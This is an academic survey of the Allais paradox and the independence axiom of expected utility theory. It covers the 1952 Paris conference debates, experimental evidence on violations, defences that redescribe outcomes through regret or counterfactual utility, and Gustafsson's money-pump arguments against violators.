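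Mongin argues from the proceedings of a conference held in Paris in May 1952 that Allais and the other participants were debating whether a rational person should follow expected utility theory. Textbooks usually present Allais's problem as evidence that the theory misdescribes behaviour, but hardly anyone at the conference defended it as a description. Samuelson called it "rather insignificant" as an explanation of how real people behave, and Savage did not object when Allais remarked that it didn't apply to them.

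Allais thought rationality required only an ordered set of preferences, the use of objective probabilities where they exist, and a dominance rule against choosing a lottery with worse chances across the board. Expected utility theory also requires the independence axiom. To find out whether rationality requires it too, he proposed observing the choices of people whom everyone considers rational, which he called "the experimental definition of rationality". He meant his two choices as a test of this kind.

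Allais defended choosing 1A and 2B mainly on grounds of prudence. A very prudent person takes a large sum when it is certain. In the second choice, neither option is certain and the chances of winning are almost equal, so she takes the bigger prize. Allais also argued that the chances in a lottery complement each other. Eleven chances in 100 of winning a million mean something different when the other 89 also pay a million than when they pay nothing. This contradicts Samuelson's view that mutually exclusive results cannot interact.

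The engineer Morlat had put a grimmer example to the same conference, in which no option is certain.

| Option | Guillotine | 1,000 francs | 2,000 francs | 1,000,000 francs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious, low danger | 1% | 49% | 50% | – |
| Bold, low danger | 2% | 48% | – | 50% |
| Cautious, high danger | 49% | 1% | 50% | – |
| Bold, high danger | 50% | – | – | 50% |

Moving from low to high danger turns 48 chances of 1,000 francs into 48 chances of death under either option. Morlat reported that many reasonable people are cautious when the danger is low and bold when it is high, because a 49% risk of death and a 50% risk seem much the same. His example is harder than Allais's to explain as a taste for certainty, but it is also less persuasive as a defence of the choices, because the bolder option adds one percentage point to the risk of death in both cases.

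Mongin concludes that Allais had real reasons for his choices, but that these reasons show only that a rational person may violate the theory, not that she must. That was enough to rebut Samuelson, who had told the conference that the axioms followed from the notion of rationality itself. According to Mongin, economists began to read the problem differently with Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper, which used it only to test whether the theory describes how people behave.

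### Savage's revision

Allais put one or more such problems to Savage on the fringes of the conference, and Savage gave answers that violated his own theory. Savage discussed the problem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), using prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. At first he preferred the certain $500,000 in the first choice and the 10% chance of $2.5 million in the second. He then set out the prizes on 100 tickets, as in the first table, and noticed that in both choices his decision mattered only if one of tickets 1 to 11 came up. In that case, he was choosing between $500,000 and a 10-in-11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the $500,000, so he changed his second choice to the 11% chance of $500,000 and wrote that he had "corrected an error".

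Ole Hagen objected in 1972 that Savage had picked a convenient arrangement of the tickets. If the ten chances of $2.5 million in the second choice are on tickets 91 to 100 instead of 2 to 11, every probability stays the same, but deleting the tickets on which the options agree no longer makes the two choices identical. Mongin calls Savage's reasoning specious for this reason.

That seems too harsh. Anyone who accepts reduction cares only about the probabilities, so she regards the two arrangements as equally good. If she has a reason to reject the 10% chance of $2.5 million in Savage's arrangement, she has the same reason in Hagen's. Hagen's example does show that Savage's table should persuade only those who accept both reduction and the sure-thing principle. Allais, who rejected the sure-thing principle, could reply that tickets 12 to 100 make the first option safe, and that deleting them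 removes the reason for choosing it.

### How common the violations are

Allais ran the first survey in 1952, giving a long questionnaire to correspondents and to members of his seminar. He analysed about a hundred replies. In 1979 he published some of the findings and reported that 46% of respondents had violated expected utility theory in his main problem. He had picked the respondents himself, and the two groups didn't answer exactly the same questions.

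Kahneman and Tversky used smaller sums and 72 respondents. In the first choice, 82% preferred 2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, 83% preferred a 33% chance of 2,500 to a 34% chance of 2,400. They reported that 61% made both choices. If the same 72 people answered both questions, the overlap should be at least 65%, so either one of the figures is slightly off or the groups differed slightly. Either way, most respondents violated the axiom. Mongin considers this result less representative than others of the period, which mostly lie between 27% and 42%, because Kahneman and Tversky chose their numbers artfully.

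People still violate the axiom when they are shown which results the options share. In a 1968 study of business people, Kenneth MacCrimmon described investments whose returns depended on a draw from 100 balls, much as in Savage's table, and about 40% of the initial choices broke the rule. He and Stig Larsson later varied the prizes and probabilities systematically, though with only 19 subjects. They found that the violations depended on the relative size of the prizes, not their absolute size, and that some persisted when a suitable risky option replaced the certain one. In their study and others, the common-ratio effect was more frequent than Allais's pattern.

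### Preference or noise?

People sometimes answer the same question differently within minutes, so a pair of inconsistent choices may not reflect inconsistent preferences. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024) that this noise can produce a common-ratio effect even among people whose underlying preferences show no such effect.

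In Kahneman and Tversky's example, suppose everyone maximises expected utility, with u(0) = 0, u(3,000) = 0.85 and u(4,000) = 1. The certain 3,000 then beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 0.85 to 0.80, a margin of 0.05. Cutting both chances to a quarter reduces the margin to 0.0125. If people make random errors of the same typical size in both choices, errors large enough to mislead 20% of them in the first choice would mislead roughly 40% in the second, because the margin is smaller. About a third of the group would then show the common-ratio effect and about an eighth the opposite pattern, though nobody's preferences violate the axiom.

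To avoid this problem, McGranaghan and colleagues asked participants for valuations. A participant might state what guaranteed sum is as good as an 80% chance of 4,000, and then what sum, received with a 25% chance, is as good as a 20% chance of 4,000. An expected-utility maximiser gives the same answer to both. In an online experiment with 900 participants, they found no systematic common-ratio preference. They also gave the same people ordinary paired choices and used these to show that noise could generate the effect.

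Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are biased too. If the errors are in utility, converting them into money through a curved utility function makes overestimates and underestimates unequal, so they don't cancel out. The errors also matter more when the chances are small. They recommend a stricter test with paired choices, in which there is a common-ratio effect only if people choose the safer option more than half the time in one problem and less than half the time in the other. In the example above, errors push the choices towards an even split but never past it, while Kahneman and Tversky's 65% is past it.

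A 2023 survey by Blavatskyy and colleagues found evidence consistent with the common-ratio effect in 78% of 143 experimental studies. On the stricter test, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the effect in 41% of those studies and its reverse in 7%. Some kinds of noise can still distort the test's results. Errors can reverse the majority if those who prefer the gamble do so strongly and the rest only mildly prefer the safer option. Echenique and Tserenjigmid acknowledge that a wide range of data is compatible with expected utility if one allows arbitrary noise, but they point out that a test allowing that much noise would rarely detect a real violation.

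Their test finds the effect in only 10% of cases in McGranaghan and colleagues' data, and its reverse in another 10%. They attribute the difference to the narrow range of prizes and probabilities that researchers have traditionally used. The effect is strong within that range and weaker outside it. So although the 143 studies are good evidence that the effect exists, they don't reliably show how often people violate independence in general.

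Simple noise is a worse explanation of Allais's own pattern. The difference in expected utility between 1A and 1B equals the difference between 2A and 2B, so if errors are equally large in both problems, people should choose the safer option equally often in each. Such errors could not produce the result in Kahneman and Tversky's version, where 82% chose the safer option in one problem and 17% in the other.

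The pattern still depends on the prizes and probabilities used. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) examines both effects over a wide range of each and finds regularities that the leading alternatives to expected utility do not fit. A Caltech abstract for an earlier talk on a related project reports small common-ratio preferences but a systematic preference for the reverse of Allais's pattern, in which people take more risk when the shared result is good. The reverse pattern is a problem for anyone who takes Allais's pattern to reveal a single, stable attitude to risk, but expected utility theory excludes it too.

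### Do people stand by their violations?

If violations are mistakes, people should correct them, as Savage corrected his, once someone explains the axiom. MacCrimmon tested this in 1968 by having subjects read one argument for independence and one for preferring certainty, then interviewing them. They moved towards the axiom during the interviews, but he may have unintentionally persuaded them while checking that they understood.

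In 1974, Paul Slovic and Tversky ran a test without an interviewer. They gave 29 subjects Allais's problem, had each read an argument against his or her own answer, and then asked them to choose again. This time, 17 chose as Allais would. In a second experiment, 39 other subjects rated both arguments before making any choice. They tended to rate Allais's argument higher, but most then chose in line with expected utility theory. The first experiment suggests that people can knowingly violate the axiom. The second makes it hard to say what they really accept, and Slovic and Tversky drew no firm conclusion.

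Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, designed a more careful test with 110 participants, mainly undergraduates at Ohio State University. The participants first saw general rules, with coloured circles standing for lotteries they did not know. They decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to choose for themselves, and these decisions could affect their pay. One rule was independence, and 83% selected it. Only 14% selected its reverse, under which a person who picks A over B gets the mixture containing B.

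The participants then chose between lotteries that Nielsen and Rehbeck had picked to provoke violations, and 75% of those who had selected independence broke it at least once. Finally, participants were shown each conflict and could drop the rule, change their lottery choices, do both, or do neither. Nielsen and Rehbeck repeated the test for independence online with 500 people.

| Rule and sample | Conflicts | Left as they were | Dropped the rule | Changed lotteries to fit | Other |
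|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
| Reversed rule, laboratory | 29 | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Reversed rule, online | 216 | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

Across all six axioms in the laboratory study, participants changed their lottery choices in 47% of conflicts with an axiom and dropped the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that people often regard their violations as mistakes. The case is weaker for independence. In the laboratory, participants sided with the axiom about twice as often as they abandoned it, but in nearly half of the conflicts they did neither. Tiredness may partly explain this, since participants tended to leave more conflicts unresolved towards the end.

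The online results fit less well with the claim that people were correcting errors. Online participants changed their lotteries to fit a deliberately senseless rule as often as to fit independence. Some may have misunderstood the rules or gone along with whatever they had selected earlier. The better reasoners didn't favour the axiom either. Among people who scored above average on a test of reflective thinking, 27% changed their lotteries and 30% dropped independence, compared with 36% and 17% of those who scored below average.

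*Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) reports a modified version of the experiment that found less support for the axioms. Between about 40% and just over 80% of participants initially selected each axiom, whereas the rates in the original were uniformly high. About a quarter of participants violated an axiom in a way that allowed a clear interpretation, and nearly 70% of those violations were intentional. The study covers transitivity, dominance, consistency and branch independence, the rule that a preference between two mixtures should stay the same when their shared part changes. Allais's choices break this last rule, but the 70% is an overall figure and may not hold for branch independence alone.

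### From choices to rationality

The fact that many people violate independence does not by itself refute it as a claim about how people ought to choose, just as common mistakes in long division do not refute arithmetic. The comparison is doubtful, though, because people normally admit an error in division when shown the working, while many who violate independence do not admit a mistake when the violation is explained to them.

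The evidence matters most for claims that the axiom is obvious. Savage told the Paris conference that "nobody would like deliberately to contravene" his axioms. This is a claim about what people want on reflection, and the subjects who still chose as Allais would after reading the argument against him are evidence that it is false. Other defences do not depend on what people find obvious. If Samuelson's argument from exclusive outcomes is sound, or if violators can be led into a sure loss, the axiom may bind even people who reject it.

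Mongin proposes an experiment in which subjects choose between lotteries, rate general rules of conduct, and then choose again. The experimenter would count as rational only those whose final choices fit the rules they endorse, and would then see which rules they favour. A doctoral thesis by Vincent Eli (2017) tried something similar and found that more such subjects endorsed a rule of preferring certainty than a rule from expected utility theory. Mongin says the result needs checking with a wider set of rules.

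Even if violators of the axiom do consistently act on a rule they endorse, that would establish less than Allais wanted. A gambler who believes that red is due after a run of black, and who always bets that way, also acts on a rule he endorses. This consistency would show that violators don't misunderstand their own standards, but it wouldn't show that the standards are good. Nor would it show what they care about. Someone who picks 1B and draws ticket 1 gets nothing after turning down a certain million. If her regret is part of the result, a table that lists only money omits part of what she was choosing between.

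## Can the violations be removed by describing outcomes more fully?

Someone who turns down a certain million and wins nothing ends up with the same money as someone who loses a long shot, but she may feel much worse. If an outcome includes everything the agent cares about, these are two different outcomes, and choosing 1A and 2B in Allais's problem need not violate independence. Stefánsson cites the philosophers Paul Weirich and John Broome for this defence, which changes one entry in the table of Allais's tickets.

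| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| 1B | Nothing, with regret | $5 million | $1 million |
| 2A | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| 2B | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

The contradiction between 1A and 2B arose because "nothing" had the same utility everywhere. Let plain nothing have utility 0 and nothing with regret have utility r. The two preferences then require:

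1A over 1B: 0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01r.

2B over 2A: 0.10u($5M) > 0.11u($1M).

Both hold if r is far enough below zero. If u($1M) = 1 and u($5M) = 1.11, r must be below −0.1, which means the regret must be a little more than a tenth as bad as winning a million is good. If u($5M) = 1.2, r must be below −1. Mild regret can explain the choices of someone who was nearly undecided, but someone who values the $5 million much more highly would need to expect severe regret.

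### Regret and disappointment

Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, object that the new table is incomplete. Someone who picks 1A and draws ticket 5 has missed out on $5 million, and may regret that too. Once the table includes every regret, the result depends on the relative strength of the regrets.

The balance is the same in both of Allais's choices if regret means comparing one's prize with what the other option would have paid on the same ticket. On ticket 1, someone who chose 1B or 2B has missed a million. On tickets 12 to 100 the two options pay the same, whether a million or nothing, so there is nothing to regret. A person who compares prizes in this way must choose either 1A and 2A or 1B and 2B, so this kind of regret does not remove the contradiction.

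A defender can answer that ticket 1 hurts less under 2B because most other tickets would have paid nothing anyway. This is closer to disappointment, which compares a result with what the same gamble might have given. Disappointment distinguishes the two cases, since getting nothing has a one-in-a-hundred chance under 1B but is the likely result under 2B. But disappointment depends on the whole lottery, which changes when it is mixed with another. If outcomes include disappointment, the mixture no longer contains the original lottery's outcomes, so independence no longer applies. Baccelli and Mongin draw a similar conclusion from the formal theories of regret and disappointment, which is that a theory can't both keep the axiom and reproduce Allais's choices.

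There is also some evidence that regret does not drive people's choices. According to *Regret theory, Allais' Paradox, and Savage's omelet* (2023), more people choose in line with expected utility when the lotteries are shown in a form that makes the shared part obvious. Its measure of regret is the same for both forms, so the paper concludes that these people were not choosing by regret. It also cites a finding that Allais's pattern disappears when every prize rises by the same substantial amount. That suggests an aversion to leaving with nothing, which differs from regret at having missed something better.

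### An excuse for every choice

The statistician Howard Raiffa presented the redescription in 1968 without endorsing it, and complained that "no longer is zero the same as zero". Tversky warned in 1975 that without limits on how to interpret outcomes, anyone can make the axioms fit any choice, which leaves the theory empty both as a description and as a standard of rationality.

Violations can be removed by labeling every outcome with the options the person turned down to get it. No outcome then occurs in two different choices, so no two choices can conflict. With these labels, a person who picks apples over oranges, oranges over pears and pears over apples satisfies transitivity, because an apple chosen over an orange counts as a different outcome from an apple turned down for a pear.

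Yet some redescriptions are plainly right. Baccelli and Mongin discuss an example by the economist Amartya Sen, in which a guest offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one. When the largest slice is missing, she takes the smaller of the other two. If outcomes are described only by the size of the slice, her preference between those two slices has reversed. But she is being polite, and consistently avoids taking the largest slice on offer. A defender of the axioms therefore needs a rule that lets descriptions of outcomes include politeness but not arbitrary labels.

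### Differences that it is rational to care about

Broome proposed such a rule in *Weighing Goods* (1991), under which two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Gustafsson uses a close variant, under which two outcomes count as the same exactly when rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. The rules could disagree about outcomes that a person may reasonably be unable to rank, since she then neither prefers one nor is indifferent. If rational preferences must be complete, the rules agree.

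Gustafsson applies his version to a man who prefers staying at home to going to Rome, going to Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. He has the last preference because he believes that staying at home would be cowardly if the alternative were mountaineering. He may reasonably care about being a coward, but not about the mere fact that the alternative was mountaineering. So staying at home as a coward and staying at home without being one count as different outcomes, and his preferences no longer form a cycle.

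Describing the second outcome as staying at home without cowardice also solves a technical problem. The axioms require preferences between all pairs of outcomes, but nobody could choose between mountaineering and "staying at home when the only alternative is Rome". Someone could, at least in principle, choose between mountaineering and a stay at home that involves no cowardice.

The rule allows Allais's problem to be redescribed for anyone who would feel regret, because it is rational to prefer nothing to nothing plus a painful feeling. It does not settle the case of a person who feels no regret but still thinks it worse to get nothing after giving up a certain million. To apply the rule to her, one must first decide whether that preference is rational, which is what Allais and Savage were arguing about. With this rule, independence depends on a prior judgement about what people may reasonably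 care about, so it is no longer a purely formal test of consistency.

The philosopher James Dreier also objected, in 1996, that someone may not have the preference that would make her choices rational. A guest who takes the middle slice through carelessness is not consistent just because a polite guest would do the same. Baccelli and Mongin agree and would rather distinguish outcomes by the agent's actual preferences, though they admit that these are hard to discover. If someone says she would have regretted choosing 1B, that doesn't establish that she sees the outcome on ticket 1 as the theorist's table describes it.

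The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, rejects both Broome's rule and Gustafsson's. Suppose rationality requires indifference between x and y, but someone prefers x and would pay to get it. Under either rule, her utility function must give x and y the same value, so paying for x violates expected utility theory. Schwarz thinks only her desire is irrational, since her choice serves it perfectly well. He would let outcomes include whatever an agent cares about, reasonable or not, and accepts that any behaviour will then fit the theory. He says economists who want to predict demand need a more restrictive theory, but that they are working on a different problem.

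Schwarz is right that a theory of how to pursue one's goals need not also judge the goals. But his version of expected-utility theory gives a defender of independence no argument against Allais. If any behaviour fits the theory, so does choosing 1A and 2B, and a critic can accept the axiom and still defend those choices.

### Valuing what might have been

Richard Bradley and Stefánsson defend Allais's choices without relying on feelings. They build on Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which assigns desirability to propositions and not only to final results. *Counterfactual Desirability* (2017) adds propositions about what would have happened otherwise, such as "I would have won a million if I had chosen 1A". *What Is Risk Aversion?* (2019) adds propositions about chances, such as "I had a 10% chance of winning". A person may then find it worse to get nothing when she could have had a million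 for certain than when getting nothing was likely anyway, even if she feels the same in both cases.

In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a proposition is the probability-weighted average of the desirabilities of the ways it could be true. For a chance p of winning some prize, this gives

V(chance p) = p × V(winning, after a chance of p) + (1 − p) × V(losing, after a chance of p).

If the desirability of winning and of losing doesn't depend on p, the chance of winning, then the value of the gamble rises linearly with p, as expected utility theory requires. If losing is worse when a win was nearly certain, the relationship is no longer linear. Going from a 99% chance to certainty can then be worth more than going from 10% to 11%, which is the attitude behind Allais's pattern.

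This proposal keeps the averaging but gives up independence for ordinary lotteries, so Stefánsson lists it among the alternatives to von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory rather than with the redescriptions meant to save it. Still, Bradley's 2017 book largely endorses redescription for both Allais's and Ellsberg's problems, according to Mongin and Baccelli's *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (2020). The proposal helpfully identifies the disputed assumption that once the result is known, it no longer matters how likely it was.

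### A utility function for roads not taken

Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) develop a related idea in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, responding to a dispute among statisticians. A doctor may think it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let a patient die who would have survived with it. Her utility then depends on what would have happened under the other treatment. Critics had objected that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

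Koch and colleagues enlarge the space of outcomes so that each outcome records the decision taken, the result that every available decision would have had, and relevant facts about the case, such as the patient's age. An agent whose preferences among lotteries over these records satisfy the usual four axioms maximises the expected utility of a record.

They also consider two optional axioms. The first makes the results of decisions not taken irrelevant, which reduces the theory to ordinary expected utility. The second is weaker. It lets those results matter but makes the correlations between them irrelevant, so utility is a sum of separate terms, one for the result of each possible decision. Researchers can then estimate expected utility from data, even though they never see how the same patient does under both treatments.

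To recover an Allais-type pattern, Koch and colleagues use Kahneman and Tversky's common-ratio problem, with the prizes in dollars. They borrow a formula from David Bell, one of the economists who developed regret theory in 1982. A person who receives x when the other option would have paid y gets utility

x + 1 − e^(−λ(x − y)).

When y is larger than x, the exponential term becomes a penalty for regret, and a larger λ makes the penalty grow faster with the amount missed. Koch and colleagues find that if separate draws decide what the two options pay, the formula yields both majority choices for any λ of at least 0.003. The values for λ = 0.003 are as follows.

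| Option | Average payment | Value including regret |
|---|---|---|
| $3,000 for certain | $3,000 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of $4,000 | $3,200 | 1,580 |
| 20% chance of $4,000 | $800 | −820 |
| 25% chance of $3,000 | $750 | −23,664 |

In this example, getting nothing when the other option would have paid $3,000 is as bad as losing about $8,100, and getting nothing when it would have paid $4,000 is as bad as losing about $163,000. Few people can feel regret that strong, but weaker regret can produce the same choices. Suppose there is no pleasure in having chosen well, and that getting $1,000, $3,000 or $4,000 less than the other option would have paid hurts as much as losing $10, $1,100 or $1,500, respectively. The certain $3,000 is then worth $2,992, compared with $2,980 for the 80% chance of $4,000, and the 20% chance of $4,000 is worth $580, compared with $524.50 for the 25% chance of $3,000.

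The assumption of separate draws is harder to drop. Suppose one draw from 100 tickets settles both options in the second problem. Tickets 1 to 20 pay $4,000 under the first option and $3,000 under the second, tickets 21 to 25 pay $3,000 under the second option only, and the rest pay nothing. Every difference between the options is the same as in the first problem but a quarter as likely, so anyone who follows Bell's formula makes the same choice in both problems. The formula therefore can't explain why many of MacCrimmon's business people violated the axiom when a single draw determined all the returns.

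Independence holds on the enlarged space because each record includes the decision taken. Two options in the same choice therefore never share an outcome, so they have no common part that the axiom requires people to ignore. Transitivity holds for a similar reason. Consider three lotteries that each pay one of three amounts with equal probability: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. Someone who only wants to win more than the other option would have paid prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the preferred lottery has five chances in nine of paying more. These preferences do not form a cycle on the enlarged space, because having A when B was the alternative differs from having A when C was.

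The critics gave the example of a Russian roulette player choosing between two guns, the first with a one-in-six risk of death and the second with a one-in-seven risk. He gives one point to surviving with the first gun when the second would have killed him, and half a point to surviving with the second when the first would have killed him. If the risks are independent, the first gun has an expected score of 5/42 and the second 3/42, so he picks the one more likely to kill him. Koch and colleagues reply that the same numbers could be sensible for a judge who thinks it worse to cause a crime by imposing bail than to fail to prevent one. They are right that what a utility function should contain depends on the situation. But the player satisfies all four axioms on the enlarged space, so distinguishing his preferences from the judge's again requires a rule like Broome's in addition to the axioms.

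### A gift whose result the giver never learns

Allais's problem mixes two possible reasons for choosing 1A: the feelings a person expects to have and a preference for certainty in itself. A bequest to charity can separate them, because the donor won't be alive to learn the result. Suppose a woman is deciding which medical programme to name in her will, and a draw after her death will determine how many children it cures. The choices are Allais's, with 100 cured children in place of $1 million and 500 in place of $5 million. In the first choice, she picks the programme that is certain to cure 100. In the second, she picks a 10% chance of curing 500 over an 11% chance of curing 100.

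She will never learn the result, so she can't regret it or be disappointed by it, and the children don't know about the draw. She might feel uneasy about a gamble while she is still alive, and her outcomes could include that feeling, but suppose she is calm and just thinks the certain programme is better. The defence based on feelings then fails, and her choices violate independence. If feelings fully explained Allais's pattern, people should stop showing it when they know they will never learn the result.

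A defender could still redescribe the bad result as "no child cured, although 100 certainly would have been". But in both choices, if ticket 1 comes up, the other programme would have cured the same 100 children, so the loss of that cure doesn't distinguish the two results. They differ only in what would have happened on tickets that were not drawn. Someone who cares only about the children has no reason to distinguish the results on that basis, so under Broome's rule her choices remain a violation. To excuse them, the defender must say that it is reasonable for her to care how certain the cure was, even after the draw has settled who gets it. That was Allais's view, and Samuelson and Savage defended the axiom by rejecting it.

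## Can someone who violates independence be led into a sure loss?

Allais and Savage disagreed about what a rational person may care about, and neither could refute the other. A money-pump argument is meant to avoid such disagreements by starting from the violator's own preferences. She faces a series of offers that leads her to pay for something she could have kept for free, even though she knows all the offers in advance. Such a series exists for people with the usual violations of independence if they look ahead, judge each choice only by what can still happen, and accept the reduction of compound lotteries.

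### Decision trees and looking ahead

A decision tree is a diagram of choices and chance events in the order they happen. At a choice node, the agent chooses which branch to follow, and at a chance node, an event such as a die roll determines the branch. A plan specifies what to do at every choice node the agent might reach while following the plan.

Gustafsson introduces money pumps with an academic who prefers being a full professor to being an associate professor, associate to assistant, and assistant to full. She has an offer of the full professorship. For $20 the dean exchanges it for the assistant post, for another $20 he exchanges that for the associate post, and for a third $20 he gives her back the full professorship, leaving her with her original offer and $60 less.

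This scheme works if she treats each offer as her last, which Gustafsson calls myopic choice. If she knows about all three offers, she can use backward induction, which means working out the last choice first and reasoning back to the start. At the third offer, she would exchange the associate post for the full professorship, so accepting the second offer would leave her with the full professorship less $60. She prefers the assistant post less $20, so she would refuse the second offer. Accepting the first offer therefore gets her the assistant post for $20, which she prefers to the full professorship. The pump fails because she pays only once, for something she wants.

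The dean can still exploit her by changing the order. He first offers to let her keep the full professorship, with no further offers, for $20. If she refuses, he will offer to exchange the full professorship for the associate post, and if she refuses that too, for the assistant post. She would accept the last offer. Foreseeing this, she would accept the second, because she prefers the associate post to the assistant one. Refusing to pay would therefore make her an associate professor, and she would rather pay $20 to remain a full one. She could have kept the full professorship for nothing by refusing all three offers.

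Sophisticated choice means predicting one's own later choices and taking them into account when choosing now. It protects the academic from the first scheme but exposes her to the second.

### The Independence Money Pump

The bettor who values a gamble at the average of its mean and its lowest payment violates independence in the same way as the person in Gustafsson's example with prizes of $1 million and $3 million. She prefers a sure $1 million to an even chance of $3 million, which she values at $750,000. But she prefers a one-in-three chance of $3 million, which she values at $500,000, to a two-in-three chance of $1 million, which she values at about $333,000.

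Let A be the sure $1 million, B the even chance of $3 million, and C nothing. A die roll provides the two-in-three chance. If the die shows 1 to 4, she gets A or B, depending on which lottery she holds. If it shows 5 or 6, she gets C. A coin toss decides whether B yields the $3 million.

*Money pumping*, a post on LessWrong, describes a simple way to exploit such a person. Suppose she holds the two-in-three chance of $1 million. For a small fee, the exploiter swaps it for the one-in-three chance of $3 million. Then he rolls the die. If it shows 1 to 4, she now has a coin toss for $3 million, and he charges another fee to swap it for a certain $1 million. Whatever the die shows, she gets what her original lottery would have given her, less the fees. According to the post, however, someone who violates independence can see this coming and compensate. A sophisticated bettor would realise that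 the first swap leads back to the lottery she already has, and would refuse it.

Gustafsson's pump starts her with the other lottery, the one-in-three chance of $3 million. The exploiter tells her that he will make up to two offers:

- Before the die roll, she can pay $10,000 to keep her lottery and hear no more from him.
- If she refuses, and the die then shows 1 to 4, he will offer her $1 million in exchange for the coin toss.

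She considers the second offer first. If she reached it, she would choose a sure $1 million over an even chance of $3 million. So refusing the first offer would in effect give her a two-in-three chance of $1 million. Paying gives her a one-in-three chance of $3 million, less $10,000. She values that at $490,000 and refusing at $333,000, so she pays.

| Plan | Die 1–4, heads | Die 1–4, tails | Die 5–6 |
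|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | $3,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Pay at the start | $2,990,000 | −$10,000 | −$10,000 |
| Refuse, then take the million | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |

Paying leaves her $10,000 worse off in every column than refusing both offers. The exploiter takes no risk, since he never has to produce the million. In return for her money, he only withdraws an offer she was free to decline. The bettor would pay up to about $167,000 for this, for the same reason that she would pay to avoid a free tip about a horse race.

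She is certain to lose compared with the first row of the table, but not compared with the third, which shows what would have happened if she had not paid. Compared with that row, she gains $1.99 million in the first column and loses in the other two.

She loses money in Gustafsson's scheme because she looks ahead. If she kept her lottery at the start without thinking about the second offer, she would pay nothing and end up in the third row. She would then hold the lottery she had ranked lower, but she wouldn't be worse off in every state. The scheme in *Money pumping*, by contrast, works on people who don't look ahead.

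Some philosophers distrust backward induction because it can require an agent to rely on her own rationality even after she has made an irrational choice. Gustafsson's tree avoids this problem because backward induction recommends paying at once, after which she has no more choices to make. He needs to assume only that she stays rational, and expects to stay rational, as long as she has made no irrational choice. Suppose refusing the first offer were rational. She would then still be rational at the second offer and would take the million, and she could predict this. Refusing would therefore get her the two-in-three chance of $1 million when paying would have given her something she prefers, so refusing is irrational.

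### A pump for Allais's and Ellsberg's choices

Someone who chooses 1A and 2B in Allais's problem may escape this pump. It works only if she has a preference between A and B on their own. Here A is a sure $1 million and B is a 10-in-11 chance of $5 million. Allais's two choices don't include that comparison, and she might be indifferent between them.

Gustafsson's second pump uses only choices she actually makes. It adapts a decision tree by Howard Raiffa, whose own versions did not leave the agent worse off in every state. A coin toss decides which of Allais's problems she faces, and then someone draws one of the 100 tickets. She starts with 2A if the coin lands heads and 1B if it lands tails, the option she likes less in each problem. Before the toss, the exploiter offers to leave her alone for $1,000. If she refuses, then after the toss he will offer her the option she prefers for $2,000.

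| Plan | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse every offer | 2A | 1B |
| Pay at the start | 2A less $1,000 | 1B less $1,000 |
| Refuse at the start, then exchange | 2B less $2,000 | 1A less $2,000 |

If $2,000 is a small sum to her, she would make the exchange whichever way the coin landed, so refusing at the start leads to the third row. But before the toss, all three rows offer a 5% chance of winning $5 million, a 50% chance of winning $1 million and a 45% chance of winning nothing. The exchanges only move these prizes to different combinations of coin and ticket. She expects refusing to leave her with the same chances less $2,000, so she prefers to pay $1,000 at the start. Whichever ticket is drawn and however the coin lands, she ends up $1,000 worse off than if she had refused every offer.

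The same tree works for Ellsberg's urn, with smaller fees. If the coin lands heads, she holds the bet on red or yellow and can exchange it for the one on black or yellow. If it lands tails, she holds the bet on black and can exchange it for the one on red. She would want the exchange in either case. If she keeps her bets, she wins on heads with a red or yellow ball and on tails with a black one, so her chance of winning is exactly one half whatever the urn contains. If she exchanges them, she wins on heads with a black or yellow ball and on tails with a red one, and her chance is again one half. The coin removes the unknown odds she wanted to avoid, so before the toss she has no reason to pay for the exchange, and she pays the smaller fee to prevent herself from paying the larger one later.

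This pump needs a dominance principle that the first one does not. Under this principle, one gamble is better than another if their equally likely outcomes can be paired so that each outcome of the second is a slightly worse version of its partner. Gustafsson argues that even people who dislike risk should accept this, since the worse gamble is no safer. He notes that Buchak, who defends Allais's choices, accepts a stronger principle.

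### What the arguments assume

Both pumps share several premises:

- The agent uses backward induction at every node that she can reach without an irrational choice.
- Decision-tree separability: whether a choice is rational depends only on what she can still reach from that node.
- Unexploitability: it is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept by walking away from every offer.
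- A margin of preference: someone who prefers one prospect to another would give up at least some small amount to get it.
- Invulnerability: if certain preferences force a person to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.
- The decision tree in question is possible.

These premises are enough to show that someone can be led into a sure loss if they prefer A to B but prefer the mixture containing B to the one containing A. This establishes only the weak version of independence, which says that mixing must never reverse a preference, and the stronger versions require further premises.

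| Target | Additional premises |
|---|---|
| Weak strict-preference version | None |
| Allais's and Ellsberg's choices | Dominance for equally likely outcomes |
| Strong strict-preference version | Completeness, transitivity, and a rule that making one possible prize worse makes the lottery worse |
| Biconditional version | The same, and a rule that a prospect is always better than a worse version of itself |

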